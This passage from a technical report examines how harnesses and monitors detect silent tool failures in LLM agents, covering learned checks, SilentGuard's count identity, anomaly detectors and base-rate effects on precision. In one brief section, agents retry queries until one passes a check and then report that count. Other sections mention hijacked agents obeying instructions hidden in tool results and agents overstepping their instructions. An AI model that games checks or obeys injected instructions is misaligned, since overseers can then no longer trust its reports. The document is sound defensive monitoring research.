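Learning from past responses assumes that they were correct. Because a property must hold in every sample, one bad response can prevent the program from learning a useful check. If one of 1,000 past refund replies has an amount of −$25, the program will not learn that amounts are positive, and later negative amounts will pass. A fault that affects every sample becomes the expected result. The shop's refund tool always dropped the status from Stripe's reply, so the monitor would learn that refund replies have no status. Once an engineer repaired the tool, the monitor would flag correct replies for containing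 a new field.

Silent failures raise no errors, so selecting past runs without errors does not exclude them. Before the program learns from the responses, someone has to compare at least a sample of them with an independent record, such as the payments listed in the shop's Stripe account.

The method also assumes that the tool has not changed. If a provider adds a field to every reply, the monitor will flag every reply until someone updates the checks. The trial on public tools provides little evidence about this problem, because it used responses from the same recorded collection for both learning and testing. A company could store the tool's version number with the checks and have a person review what changed after each update. Relearning automatically would be risky, because the program would also learn to accept new faults.

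Finally, the sample has to include unusual but legitimate results. Suppose 1% of refunds are correctly "pending" when Stripe replies, and the monitor reads Stripe's reply directly. The chance that a sample of 45 refunds contains no pending ones is 0.99⁴⁵, or about 64%. In that case, the program learns that the status is always "succeeded" and flags every pending refund. In the other 36% of cases, "pending" becomes an accepted category, and the monitor doesn't flag the refund that is stuck because the shop's balance is too low. A sample needs about 300 refunds to have a 95% chance of including at least one pending refund.

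A busy shop collects 300 refund samples quickly, but other high-risk actions are rare. If an agent carries out two bulk deletions a month, collecting 300 samples takes more than twelve years. Learned checks are therefore weakest for some of the actions that most need them. Practice runs on a test account can supply more samples if the account contains the same unusual cases as the real one.

Documentation can fill some of these gaps. In *SATORI*, Alonso, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2025) used a language model to propose checks from the descriptions of response fields. They compared these with checks from a later version of AGORA, which learns from responses. They warn that AGORA may produce wrong or incomplete checks if the sample lacks variety or contains faults. On 17 operations from 12 commercial services, the two methods together found 90% of the correct checks in a labelled set, and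 each was better at finding certain kinds. *MASTOR* (2026) derives checks from a service's source code, which can reveal cases that no recorded response contains. A shop could do this for its own refund tool, but not for Stripe's service.

Stripe's documentation lists "pending" as a valid status, so a check based on the documentation would pass every pending refund, including the stuck one. A check learned from 45 successful refunds would flag every pending refund, including those that will arrive the next day. To tell stuck refunds from those that will still arrive, the shop still needs its own rule that a refund must leave the pending state within two days.

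## Testing a result with further queries

Neither a published schema nor a learned check can expose a wrong result that has every property of a correct one. Suppose the shop is preparing the purge of inactive accounts described earlier, and its agent queries the customer database for the number of accounts inactive for five years. The correct number is 40,000, but the agent misspells the filter's name, so the database ignores the filter and returns 200,000, the total number of accounts. The reply has a success status and a positive whole number in the right field. If the shop uses that number as the expected total for its change window, checking deletions against it will not catch the deletion of every customer.

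In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi present SilentGuard, which looks for such errors by sending the tool more queries and testing whether the answers are consistent. Like Outcome Monitors, SilentGuard deals only with wrong answers from tools and cannot detect whether the agent asked the right question.

### The count identity

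Let *N*(A) be the number of records that meet condition A. Each of these records either meets a second condition, B, or doesn't, and no record does both. The two groups therefore add up to the whole:

*N*(A and B) + *N*(A and not B) = *N*(A)

Suppose the shop's database holds 120 refunds from June, of which 30 are pending. The agent asks for the number of pending June refunds. The harness then sends two more queries, one to count the June refunds that are not pending and one to count all June refunds. A correct tool returns 30, 90 and 120, and 30 + 90 = 120. If the tool ignores the filter on pending status, it returns 120 for all three queries, and 120 + 120 does not equal 120. The harness can detect the fault without knowing that the right answer is 30.

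The same sum exposes several other faults. In these examples, 100 of the 400 refunds are pending.

| Fault in the tool | June and pending | June and not pending | June | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90 | 120 | passes |
| Ignores "pending" | 120 | 120 | 120 | fails |
| Treats "and" as "or" | 190 | 330 | 120 | fails |
| Stops every count at 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | fails |
| Adds one to every count | 31 | 91 | 121 | fails |
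| Ignores "not" | 30 | 30 | 120 | fails, although 30 is right |
| Also counts "pending review" as pending | 40 | 80 | 120 | passes, although 40 is wrong |

The identity is an exact check, meaning that every correctly working tool must pass it. The last two rows show that a tool can still fail it after answering the agent's question correctly, or pass it despite a fault. In the first of these rows, the tool ignores "not", which affected only the harness's query. In the last row, the tool consistently replaces one condition with another, so the sum still works.

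The harness repeats the test for each condition in a query, because a single test can miss a fault. If the tool ignores "June" instead of "pending", it returns 100, 300 and 400, which add up, so the check passes. The test for "June" adds the pending June refunds to the pending refunds from other months and compares the sum with all pending refunds. The faulty tool returns 100 for all three, so this check fails. A query with *k* conditions needs 2*k* extra queries. In a trial of the harness without a model, testing only the last condition caught 88.0% of the results from faulty tools, and testing every condition caught 97.2%. In the other 2.8%, the fault hadn't changed the count.

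SilentGuard has exact checks for other requests too. When a tool returns a list, every record must meet the filter, no record may appear twice, and the length must match the reported total. When a service publishes its parameters, the harness rejects any request that uses an unlisted one. The harness can also change a filter's value and see whether the count changes, since an ignored filter gives the same count for any value. Dip and colleagues class this last check as exact, but a working tool would fail it if a shop had 30 pending refunds and 30 failed ones, because the two counts would match.

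### Checks without a known answer

Software testers have used this kind of reasoning since the 1990s. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) addresses programs whose output is hard to verify, such as one that finds the shortest route through a large network. A tester may not know the shortest distance from *x* to *y*, but if connections run both ways, the distance from *y* to *x* must be the same. If the route passes through *v*, the distances from *x* to *v* and from *v* to *y* must add up to the total. A program that breaks either relation has an error, but it may still be wrong even if it satisfies both.

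Segura, Parejo and colleagues brought the method to web services in *Metamorphic Testing of RESTful Web APIs*. They identified the relations by hand, 20 for Spotify and 40 for YouTube, according to *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The count identity is simpler to apply because it holds for any pair of conditions, so a harness can generate the extra queries automatically.

The method most similar to this identity comes from database testing. Never Work in Theory's *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning* (2021) summarises work by Rigger and Su, who split a query into parts and compared the combined results with the result of the whole query. They found 175 bugs in widely used databases, including 77 in which the database returned a wrong result instead of crashing or reporting an error. A user's report on MySQL's public bug tracker shows a query that returns a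 count of 25, while the counts of its parts add up to 2,525.

Rigger and Su used three parts because a condition in a database can be true, false or unknown. If ten of the 120 June refunds have no recorded status, a database may return 30 pending refunds and 80 that are not pending. These add up to only 110, so SilentGuard would flag a correct answer. A third query for refunds with no status would bring the total to 120, but SilentGuard does not send one, so its count identity is exact only for fields that always have a value.

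Totals that change between queries also cause trouble. Li and colleagues sent one query twice in quick succession and received totals of 3,216,043 and then 3,216,042. Such drift can make a correct tool fail the count identity. It can also let a faulty tool pass the value swap, because a small change in the total makes an ignored filter look as if it worked. Li and colleagues allowed for drift by setting a tolerance for each service, but a tolerance also hides small errors, such as a count that is always one too high. The count identity held on all 25 live queries that Dip and colleagues tried, which is too few to show how often drift would make it fail.

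### When the harness withholds a result

For each tool result, SilentGuard follows a fixed procedure:

1. *Release.* If all checks pass, the agent receives the result unchanged.
2. *Re-check.* If a check fails, the harness sends the same call again and releases the new result if it passes.
3. *Withhold or warn.* If the result fails again, the next step depends on the check. After a failed exact check, the harness removes the values it could not verify and tells the agent so. After a failed learned check, it leaves the data visible and adds a warning.

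The harness also checks the agent's final answer. If the answer contains a count that did not pass, the harness rejects it up to twice and then records that the count cannot be determined. An acceptable count must come from a query with at least as many conditions as any other in the run. Otherwise an agent could satisfy the check by reporting the total number of June refunds.

The third step uses the estimate mentioned earlier, 1/(*n* + 2), for the chance that a learned check fails on a correct result after *n* passes. This is the rule of succession. Let *p* be the unknown chance that a correct response breaks the learned property, and suppose that before any evidence every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so after *n* passes the average value of *p* is

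∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* / ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. SilentGuard withholds a result only if the estimate for the failed check is at most 1%, which requires 98 clean examples. It sets the estimate for exact checks to zero.

On ToolMaze, even the best-supported learned check had held on only 52 examples, which gives an estimate of 1.85%. With a cutoff of 5%, a check would need only 18 examples, and SilentGuard would have withheld data in 34.6% of the 2,448 cases where a check failed. The choice of cutoff may not matter much on that benchmark. When Dip and colleagues let learned checks withhold data on 80 new workflows, agents completed 32.1% of the runs, compared with 33.5% when the checks only triggered warnings.

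A company with more data should be careful with the cutoff, because it applies to each check separately. If a tool has 20 learned checks that each fail on 1% of correct results, and the failures are independent, about 18% of correct results will fail at least one check. The re-check doesn't help much, because a correct but unusual response will usually look just as unusual the second time.

### Silent failures in public services

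Dip and colleagues tested 15 public research APIs. They sent each one a query without a filter, the same query with the documented filter, and two or three versions with a plausible but wrong filter name. Ten of the 15 answered at least one misnamed filter with HTTP 200 and the unfiltered count. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, reported 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, or 691 times as many. iNaturalist, which collects wildlife sightings, reported 18,185 instead of 11,212, an error few readers would notice.

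Three of the APIs also ignored a filter whose value contained a typo, such as a bad date. Of the 14 APIs that the researchers could test for page limits, six returned fewer records than requested and reported no error. In all, 11 of the 15 failed silently in at least one way. The researchers made the mistakes on purpose, so the audit does not measure how often agents send a misnamed filter.

Commercial services have similar problems. Li and colleagues sent altered requests to services from 27 vendors and recorded whether each request failed openly or silently. When the vendor had stated a parameter's rules only in a written description, 44 of 61 bad requests failed silently, compared with none of 111 when the rules were in a machine-readable schema. The researchers reached the vendors through Monid, a company that offers many services under one account, and Monid's own software rejected 110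 of those 111 requests before they reached a vendor. The result therefore supports putting a validator in front of a tool, but it is only weak evidence of how carefully the vendors check requests. The researchers are affiliated with Monid and declare the interest.

One people-search service found 28,417 vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees when the request gave the size as "51,200". When the request used the more natural "51-200", the service returned 160,884, the same number as with no size filter. The count identity would probably detect this, as it does any ignored condition.

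The check would not detect a wrong term that matches nothing. Li and colleagues tested a field for a person's department that accepted 18 terms, only one of which appeared as an example in the field's description. In all 88 attempts, across twelve models, the model used a term that the service did not accept, and the service returned no records. If such a term replaced "pending" in the refund example, the counts would be 0, 120 and 120, and the check would pass.

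Dip and colleagues treat an empty result as correct because the service applied the value it received, but Li and colleagues call it a silent failure because of what the agent tells the user. In 41% of the 94 runs that ended with no records, agents told the user that no such records existed. Eleven agents tried another value before answering, but none found the records. Adding the accepted terms to the schema reduced the failures from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89, so a company can fix this problem in the tool's description and doesn't need a detector for it.

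A count identity cannot detect most of the faults reported in *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction*, the audit of the ToolUniverse collection. Its researchers confirmed 91 failures across 15 tools, of which 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper, the code that connects an agent to the API. Missing data or fields were the most common problem. The wrapper for ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, drops the field that marks which submissions contribute to a variant's overall classification. ClinicalTrials.gov's website clearly shows when a trial has posted no results, but the tool returns a success status and an empty field.

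A wrapper that drops a field drops it from every response, so repeating a query through the same wrapper won't reveal the gap. The researchers found such gaps by comparing the tool's output with the API's raw response, the documentation and the website. The audit can't show how often these tools fail, partly because the researchers say in one place that they chose the 15 tools at random and in another that they chose them based on suspected failures.

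### Warning the agent or withholding the value

Detecting a wrong count is useful only if it changes what the agent reports. To test this, Dip and colleagues built AgentOrchBench, in which an agent must find how many of 400 synthetic records match two or three conditions. The catalogue tool returns only the count, so the agent cannot inspect the records. The researchers introduced six types of fault: an ignored last condition, an ignored field in any position, a cap, "or" in place of "and", an ignored "not", and a count that is off by one. Each fault persisted, so repeating a query gave the same wrong number. Seven open models attempted 36 tasks twice with each type of fault and twice with no fault.

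| What the harness did | Wrong answers, with a fault | Correct answers, no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Warned the agent | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Warned the agent and allowed it to abstain | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| Withheld the value (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 84.9% |

The warning alone had almost no effect on the agents' answers. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on runs without faults to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, but the agents usually gave the number anyway. A short instruction that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" greatly reduced wrong answers, though their share still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. A similar instruction without the check's results left 73.3% of answers wrong, so the agents needed both permission to give that answer and a reason to do so.

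With SilentGuard, no model gave more than 4% wrong answers, partly because it hid counts that failed its check. In a variant that accepted only verified counts but left the failed ones visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong overall, and 24.8% were wrong for one model. About half of those errors came from agents that tried new queries until one passed the check, then reported that query's count.

Dip and colleagues also tested an LLM judge in four settings. It either did or did not receive the results of the harness's extra queries, and its verdict either went to the agent as advice or caused the harness to block the result. The figures are the shares of wrong answers:

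| | Verdict as advice | Harness blocks the result |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without the extra queries | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Judge with the extra queries | 71.2% | 6.1% |

Advani's judges failed to recognise false successes when they had only the trace. This experiment supports the view that such judges lack evidence, because the same model did well on the same task once it had the query results, flagging 82.4% of the runs with faults, but also 13.9% of those without. Agents that received the verdict as advice still reported the flagged count 77.4% of the time. For counts, a judge adds little to the calculation, which the harness can do without a model. SilentGuard took 18.9 seconds per run with a fault, compared with 47.2 seconds for the judge and 9.2 seconds with no protection.

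SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mainly by not answering. With it, 95.8% of runs with a fault ended without a count, and the share of correct answers in those runs fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Most of the lost correct answers probably came from the fault that ignores "not", which breaks the harness's query but leaves many of the agent's counts correct. If a quarter of all runs had a fault, agents with SilentGuard would answer 67% of the tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong, while unprotected agents would answer 90% and get 24.6% of those wrong.

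### Newer models, real services and unfamiliar faults

More capable models also reported the wrong counts. Dip and colleagues ran the benchmark with three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna:

| Wrong answers, with a fault | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Warning | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warning and permission to abstain | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
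| SilentGuard | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

Sol heeded the warnings far more than the other two models did. But the warnings also reduced the three models' accuracy on runs without faults, from 92.1% to 71.8%. When the researchers told the models to run the count check themselves, only 4.5% of answers on runs with faults were wrong, but accuracy on runs without faults fell to 20.4%, apparently because the models declined to answer most questions. SilentGuard kept accuracy on runs without faults at 98.1%. These runs took place on a company's internal platform, and its policy prevents the researchers from releasing the logs, so outsiders cannot check these runs as they can the open-model runs.

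On real services, most of the benefit came from the simpler parameter check. The seven open models answered counting questions with nine public APIs, using documentation in which the researchers had changed the name of one filter. Without protection, 89.8% of the answers were wrong and 3.5% correct. With SilentGuard, 21.3% were wrong and 69.5% correct. The parameter check alone did just as well, with 21.0% wrong, because it rejected the misnamed filter before the request went out and gave the agent a chance to correct it. Withholding a count does not give the agent the correct one.

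The parameter check does not catch errors where the parameter name is right but the value is wrong. In one test, the documentation for iNaturalist gave the wrong date format, and the API silently ignored any date in that format. Without protection, 97.1% of answers were wrong, and with only the parameter check, all of them were. With the full SilentGuard, which also swaps the filter's value, 20.0% were wrong, but only 2.9% were correct and the rest gave no count. SilentGuard missed four of the seven remaining wrong answers because the live total had changed slightly between the request and the check.

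The count identity might have added little on these services even where it applied. Dip and colleagues replayed 60 wrong answers from six of the services, and the identity would have caught eight. In 14 of the others, the agent had dropped one of the two conditions. In the remaining 38, it had written a different query that was consistent with itself, for example by searching for ordinary words instead of a value in a particular field. The API had correctly counted the results of the wrong query.

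The 1.7% on AgentOrchBench also applies only to faults that the check can detect. After fixing the design, the researchers wrote six new types of fault and ran 216 tasks through the harness without a model. Wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, but correct answers also fell, from 38.9% to 19.0%. The 53 remaining wrong counts all satisfied the identity, and SilentGuard released no wrong count in any task where the check had failed. Of those 53, 32 came from a search that matched words with the same stem, a fault similar to counting "pending review" as "pending".

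Dip and colleagues considered letting the harness repair a count by calculating it from other queries. This gave correct answers 57.3% of the time on the original faults, but on the new faults the harness marked 49 wrong repaired counts as verified. Such a mark would be dangerous before a high-risk action because it gives an operator a reason not to check further.

Whether withholding is worthwhile depends on the cost of a wrong answer. When agents had to list records instead of counting them, SilentGuard reduced wrong lists on unfamiliar faults from 37.8% to 11.5%, and correct lists from 56.7% to 7.1%. If a correct list is worth 1 and a wrong one costs *λ*, withholding does better when

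*λ* > (56.7 − 7.1) / (37.8 − 11.5) ≈ 1.9.

A wrong list of accounts to delete does far more than twice as much harm as a correct one does good. For a reading list, the harm from a wrong entry may be less than twice the benefit of a correct one.

### Why warnings helped on ToolMaze

Warnings barely changed the number of wrong counts in AgentOrchBench, but they raised completed runs from 10.9% to 28.1% in Panthi and Abdelfattah's experiments on ToolMaze. The tasks explain much of the difference. ToolMaze's faults included negative prices and temperatures in the wrong format, which an agent can recognise once a warning points to them. Many faults affected only the first call, so a retry could succeed, and the warnings listed other tools that could do the same job. In AgentOrchBench, the wrong count looked normal and came back on every call, and an agent that believed the warning had no simple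 way to get the right number.

The two experiments also measured different things. ToolMaze counts completed tasks, so an agent gains nothing by stopping. A warning can score well on this measure even if many of the failed runs still end in wrong answers.

One comparison on AgentOrchBench fits this explanation. When the warning also named tools to try next, wrong answers fell from 70.1% to 37.2%, but only 9.8% of answers were correct. In most of the other runs, the agent gave no count. The list of tools made agents less willing to report the bad number but usually did not lead them to the right one. On ToolMaze, SilentGuard has only learned checks and never withholds anything. Agents using it completed 36.0% of the runs with silent faults, slightly more than the 32.7% for a checklist combined with Panthi and Abdelfattah's monitor. The gain came from faults that disappeared on a second call.

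### Actions that change records

Almost all of this evidence concerns tools that look something up rather than actions that change records, such as deletions, payments and permission changes. Dip and colleagues classified 84 documented operations in 13 public APIs and found that 61 allow an exact check. Five of the 84 write data, and none of those five allows an exact check. The researchers list a check for writes, in which the harness reads the record afterwards and confirms that it contains the new value, but they did not test it.

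In the scarf example, such a read-back check would catch a tool that reported a refund without creating one. Like the invoice check of Mansoor and colleagues, it would pass the $105 refund, because the record matches what the agent requested.

The rest of SilentGuard's procedure needs changes to work for writes. Withholding a wrong count keeps it out of the agent's answer, but withholding the reply to a payment doesn't reverse the payment, and an agent that receives no confirmation may pay again. The re-check is also risky because it repeats the call. On ToolMaze, agents whose harness sent every call twice repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run, and with SilentGuard the figure was still 0.24. Chen and colleagues had already ruled out follow-up tests that modify a live database. For a payment, the harness should re-check by reading the payment record.

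Exact checks on reads can still protect a write if they run first. Before the purge, the harness could count the inactive accounts, the other accounts and all accounts. If the filter works, the first two counts add up to the third (40,000 + 160,000 = 200,000), and the deletion can go ahead. If the filter is misspelled and the database ignores it, all three counts are 200,000, so they don't add up and the harness can refuse to delete anything. This check takes a few queries and needs no past examples, so it suits an action that an agent performs only twice a month.

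The counts would also agree if the agent asked for accounts inactive for five months instead of five years. Li and colleagues found a milder version of this error in a car search whose documentation listed only "used" and "new". When asked for certified pre-owned cars, models requested used ones in all 23 attempts, and the service returned plausible results for the wrong cars. Comparing a tool's answers with each other can't reveal that the agent asked for the wrong thing. To catch the error in the purge, the harness has to compare the condition in the agent's request with the shop's written policy.

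## Anomaly scores for whole runs and the arithmetic of false alarms

An anomaly detector doesn't need a written policy on actions such as refunds or purges to check an agent's run. It measures how much the run differs from earlier ones, for instance in its length or the order of its tool calls, and flags it if the difference is large. This might catch failures that nobody has thought of, but unusual runs are often good ones.

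### Sixteen features of a run

In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), all but one of whom work at IBM, tested detectors of this kind on two applications in which several agents pass work to one another. One is a stock-market assistant with three agents and nine tools, for things like share prices and company transactions. The other is a research and writing assistant with nine agents and six tools.

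The researchers varied the runs by combining many user questions with different language models and system prompts (the standing instructions an agent receives). They reduced each run to 16 features covering the amount of text the models processed, the time they took, the path through the agents and tools, the prompts, and the model versions.

Of the eight methods that the researchers compared, XGBoost was the most accurate on both applications, and SVDD (support vector data description) was the more accurate of the two that learn only from normal runs. XGBoost learns from labelled examples of both normal and anomalous runs. It builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting some of the errors that the earlier trees made, and adds up their outputs. SVDD treats the features of each run as the coordinates of a point and fits the smallest sphere that contains nearly all the normal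 points. If the sphere has centre *a* and radius *R*, the detector flags a new run *x* when

‖*x* − *a*‖ > *R*.

SVDD usually transforms the coordinates first, so the boundary can follow shapes other than a sphere. A company can use SVDD without collecting labelled failures, which are scarce.

On the stock-market assistant, XGBoost classified 98.0% of the test runs correctly and SVDD 96.5%. On the writing assistant, they reached 94.8% and 89.6%.

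Pathak and colleagues report 4,275 runs in the stock-market dataset, but their counts of 1,804 normal and 2,921 anomalous runs add up to 4,725. The larger number is probably right, because 525 questions, three kinds of system prompt and three models make 4,725 combinations. Each question therefore appears in about nine runs. The researchers do not mention keeping those runs together when they split the data into training and test sets, so many test questions probably also appeared in training, which would make the test easier.

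### What counted as an anomaly

The researchers labelled a run anomalous if it left the path an expert expected for that question, contained an error status, or called any agent or tool more than once.

Explicit errors appeared in 1,245 of the 2,921 stock-market anomalies (43%) and in half of the writing assistant's anomalies. An ordinary error alert could have caught these runs, so they were not silent failures.

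Repeated calls appeared in 51% of the stock-market anomalies, and many of them may have been harmless. An agent that compares two companies may need to call the same price tool twice. In the shop, the rule would label a run anomalous whenever the agent looked up two orders for one customer. A repeated call also raises the total number of steps but not the number of distinct steps. Both numbers were among the detectors' most influential features, so a detector can score well partly by learning the labelling rule.

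None of the three conditions tests whether the result was right. If the assistant follows the expected path but reports the wrong share price, the run counts as normal. The $105 refund would also count as normal, because the agent looked up the order, called the refund tool once and received a success status.

XGBoost missed 13 of the 438 anomalies in the stock-market test, and SVDD missed the same 13 and three more. According to Pathak and colleagues, the missed anomalies tended to be short runs that left the expected path without any error or repeated call, so their features looked normal. The researchers call these "strong examples of silent failures" but do not report how many of the 438 anomalies were of this kind. Readers therefore cannot tell from a recall of 97% on all anomalies how well the detectors find the silent ones.

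### One bad run in a thousand

About 62% of the stock-market test runs were anomalous. That share has a large effect on precision, which was 99.8% for XGBoost and 97.9% for SVDD. The published precision and recall imply that XGBoost flagged one of the 271 normal test runs and SVDD flagged nine. Pathak and colleagues do not report these counts or the calculations below, which are derived from their figures.

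Let *π* be the prevalence of bad runs, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Then

precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

Suppose an agent completes 100,000 runs, one in 1,000 is bad, and both detectors keep the recall and false-positive rate from the test:

| | XGBoost | SVDD |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 100 | 100 |
| Bad runs flagged | 97 | 96 |
| Good runs flagged | 369 | 3,318 |
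| Precision | 21% | 3% |

The detectors find almost the same number of bad runs, but SVDD raises nine times as many false alarms.

The 21% is very uncertain because it is based on one false alarm. With one flag in 271 normal runs, a 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 0.01% to 2%, so XGBoost's precision could be anywhere from 5% to 91%. SVDD's nine false alarms give a narrower range, from about 1.5% to 6%. On the writing assistant, the published figures imply that XGBoost flagged 6 of 49 normal runs and SVDD flagged 12. If one run in 1,000 were bad, both would have a precision below 1%.

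Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small computer installation that records 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. A detector that catches both intrusions and flags one in 1,000 harmless events raises 100 false alarms a day, so only 2% of its alarms are right. For two thirds of its alarms to be right, it could flag only one harmless event in 100,000. The base-rate fallacy means judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the event is. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms, rather than the ability to recognise intrusions, limits an intrusion detector's performance.

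By the same arithmetic, the absence of a flag is less informative than it looks. In the example, 99.9% of all runs are good, compared with more than 99.99% of the runs that XGBoost leaves unflagged.

Researchers who test agent monitors still tend not to account for prevalence. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and that none of the evaluations varied that share. They also tested detectors for hijacked agents, which follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a tool's result. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but at a prevalence of 2% it would raise about 12 false alarms for every correct one, a precision of 7.6%.

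They also found that the false-positive rate depends on which harmless runs the detector receives. When they changed the proportion of harmless runs that looked suspicious, the same detector's precision varied between 3.9% and 11.7%. A shop could see a similar change in a week when its agent carries out a planned purge or issues an unusual number of legitimate refunds.

A published precision is therefore useful only if the prevalence is also reported. *StepShield* (2026) evaluates monitors for agents that go beyond their instructions. Its LLM judge had a recall of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%, which gave a precision of about 60% at a prevalence of 8.1%, a level the researchers call realistic. If one run in 1,000 were bad, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 1.7%.

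### Twenty chances for a false flag

A false-positive rate also depends on what the detector counts. Axelsson called this the unit of analysis problem.

Panthi and Abdelfattah's learned checks flagged 1.39% of correct results. If a run contains *n* correct results and the false flags occur independently, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − (1 − 0.0139)ⁿ.

The checks would flag about 24% of good runs with 20 calls and 50% of those with 50 calls. In 100,000 runs of 20 calls each, 100 of them bad, they would flag about 24,400 good runs. Even if the checks also caught every bad run, only 0.4% of flagged runs would be bad.

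False flags are probably not independent, because the same harmless oddity can appear in several results. If a learned check wrongly requires every refund to be "succeeded", it will flag a correctly pending refund each time the agent reads it. Dependence does not change the average number of false flags, which is 20 × 0.0139 = 0.278 per run, but it changes how they are spread across runs. The share of good runs with a false flag must lie between 1.39%, if a run's 20 results were always flagged together or not at all, and 27.8%, if no run ever had more than one false flag. In Panthi and Abdelfattah's own test on runs without faults, 14 of 114 monitored runs (12%) had at least one false warning.

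Results in different runs can also depend on one another. When a provider adds a field to its replies, a learned check may flag every run that day. A monthly average hides such days, so a company should also look at the highest daily number of flags.

One way to avoid flagging isolated oddities is to add up evidence over the run. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. In its simplest form, it keeps a running total *S*, which starts at zero and changes at each step *t*:

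*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*).

Here *x*ₜ measures how surprising the step is, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The detector raises an alarm when *S* passes a threshold. One mild surprise soon fades from the total, but several in a row add up, so the method suits an agent that gradually drifts off task. It suits high-risk actions less well, because a wrong deletion may produce only one mildly surprising step, and the records are gone by the time more evidence arrives.

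### Comparing each step with successful runs

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, looked for signs of failure inside the model. Their detector reads activations, the numbers that a model computes internally on the way to its next output. It records them just before each step in runs that are known to have succeeded, and calculates the mean *μᵢ* and standard deviation *σᵢ* of each number. If a model has *d* such numbers, the score of a new step with activations *hᵢ* is

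*z* = √( (1/*d*) Σ ((*hᵢ* − *μᵢ*)/*σᵢ*)² ).

A run's score is the highest *z* in it. An operator chooses what share of successful runs to flag, such as 10%, and sets the threshold at the score that this share exceeds. Neither the scoring nor the threshold requires failed runs.

The main test used 660 airline and retail runs from tau-bench, carried out by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that succeeded only 64 times. Naagarajan and Streif compared the activations with simpler signals:

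| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Repeated calls or text | 0.670 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Difference in wording from successful runs | 0.551 |
| LLM judge (Mistral-Small-24B) | 0.433 |

Counting the steps did almost as well as reading the model's internal state, so Naagarajan and Streif argue that researchers should report how much a detector improves on such simple measures. The activation detector's score also partly reflects length, since a longer run has more steps that could set the maximum. After they adjusted for transcript length, its AUROC fell to 0.679.

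Most of the failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped before finishing the task. The researchers found this by replaying the failed runs and testing after each step whether the correct actions could still produce the required database. The agent did something that made that impossible in only 66 of 596 failures (11%). In a typical omission, the agent looked up a customer's profile and then transferred the customer to a human without changing the reservation.

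Such a run is hard to detect because its fault is a missing step, and every step it does contain also occurs in good runs. The agent has no need to repeat itself, and a simple detector of repeated calls found a repetition in only 27% of the failed runs, compared with 14% of the successful ones. A polite handover is also the correct ending for some tasks, so the transcript may not show whether the agent should have done more. On 73 failures in which no tool returned an error, the activation detector's AUROC was only 0.624. A postcondition that reads the reservation would show directly whether the run had failed.

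For high-risk actions, the failures that matter most are those in which the agent changed something. In a separate set of runs, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.902 on 82 failures where the agent had attempted a wrong change, compared with 0.763 on 62 where it had given up. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers compared the failures with the same 21 successes they had used to build the reference. Some of the attempted changes were also easy to spot, such as one in which the agent made up the order number "#W0000000" and received the error "order not found". The result does not show that the detector would notice a valid refund for the wrong amount.

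An alert is more useful if it identifies the step that went wrong, but published scores for locating that step can mislead. On three of Naagarajan and Streif's datasets, a rule that always named the last step, without reading the run, matched the label in 67% to 96% of failures. It matched so often because the labels for omissions mark the point where the agent gave up. On failures where replay had confirmed a harmful step, the rule did no better than chance. A company that buys software to locate failures should check whether it beats this rule.

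Naagarajan and Streif also calculated precision at lower failure rates, for a detector that combined activations, tool errors and wording:

| Good runs flagged | Recall | Precision if 5% of runs fail | Precision if 1% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 25% | 6% |
| 5% | 58% | 38% | 10% |

These figures are rough because they come from the set with 21 successful runs, where 10% is about two runs. The researchers recommend using the detector to decide which runs a person should review first.

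The simplest way to reduce false alarms, also shown in the table, is to raise the threshold and accept lower recall. The drop in recall can be much larger than in the table. When Advani's word-counting detector flagged 5% of runs instead of 10%, its recall fell from 72% to 51%.

### Checking fewer actions, with narrower baselines

A company can also run its checks only on high-risk actions. Suppose each of the 100,000 runs contains 20 calls, one of which is a refund, and 100 of the refunds are bad. If the checks flag 1.39% of good calls and 80% of bad refunds, checking every call produces about 27,800 false flags and 80 correct ones, a precision of 0.3%. Checking only the refunds reduces the false flags to about 1,390 and raises precision to 5.4%. The detector is the same, but bad refunds now make up one in 1,000 of the calls it checks instead of one in 20,000.

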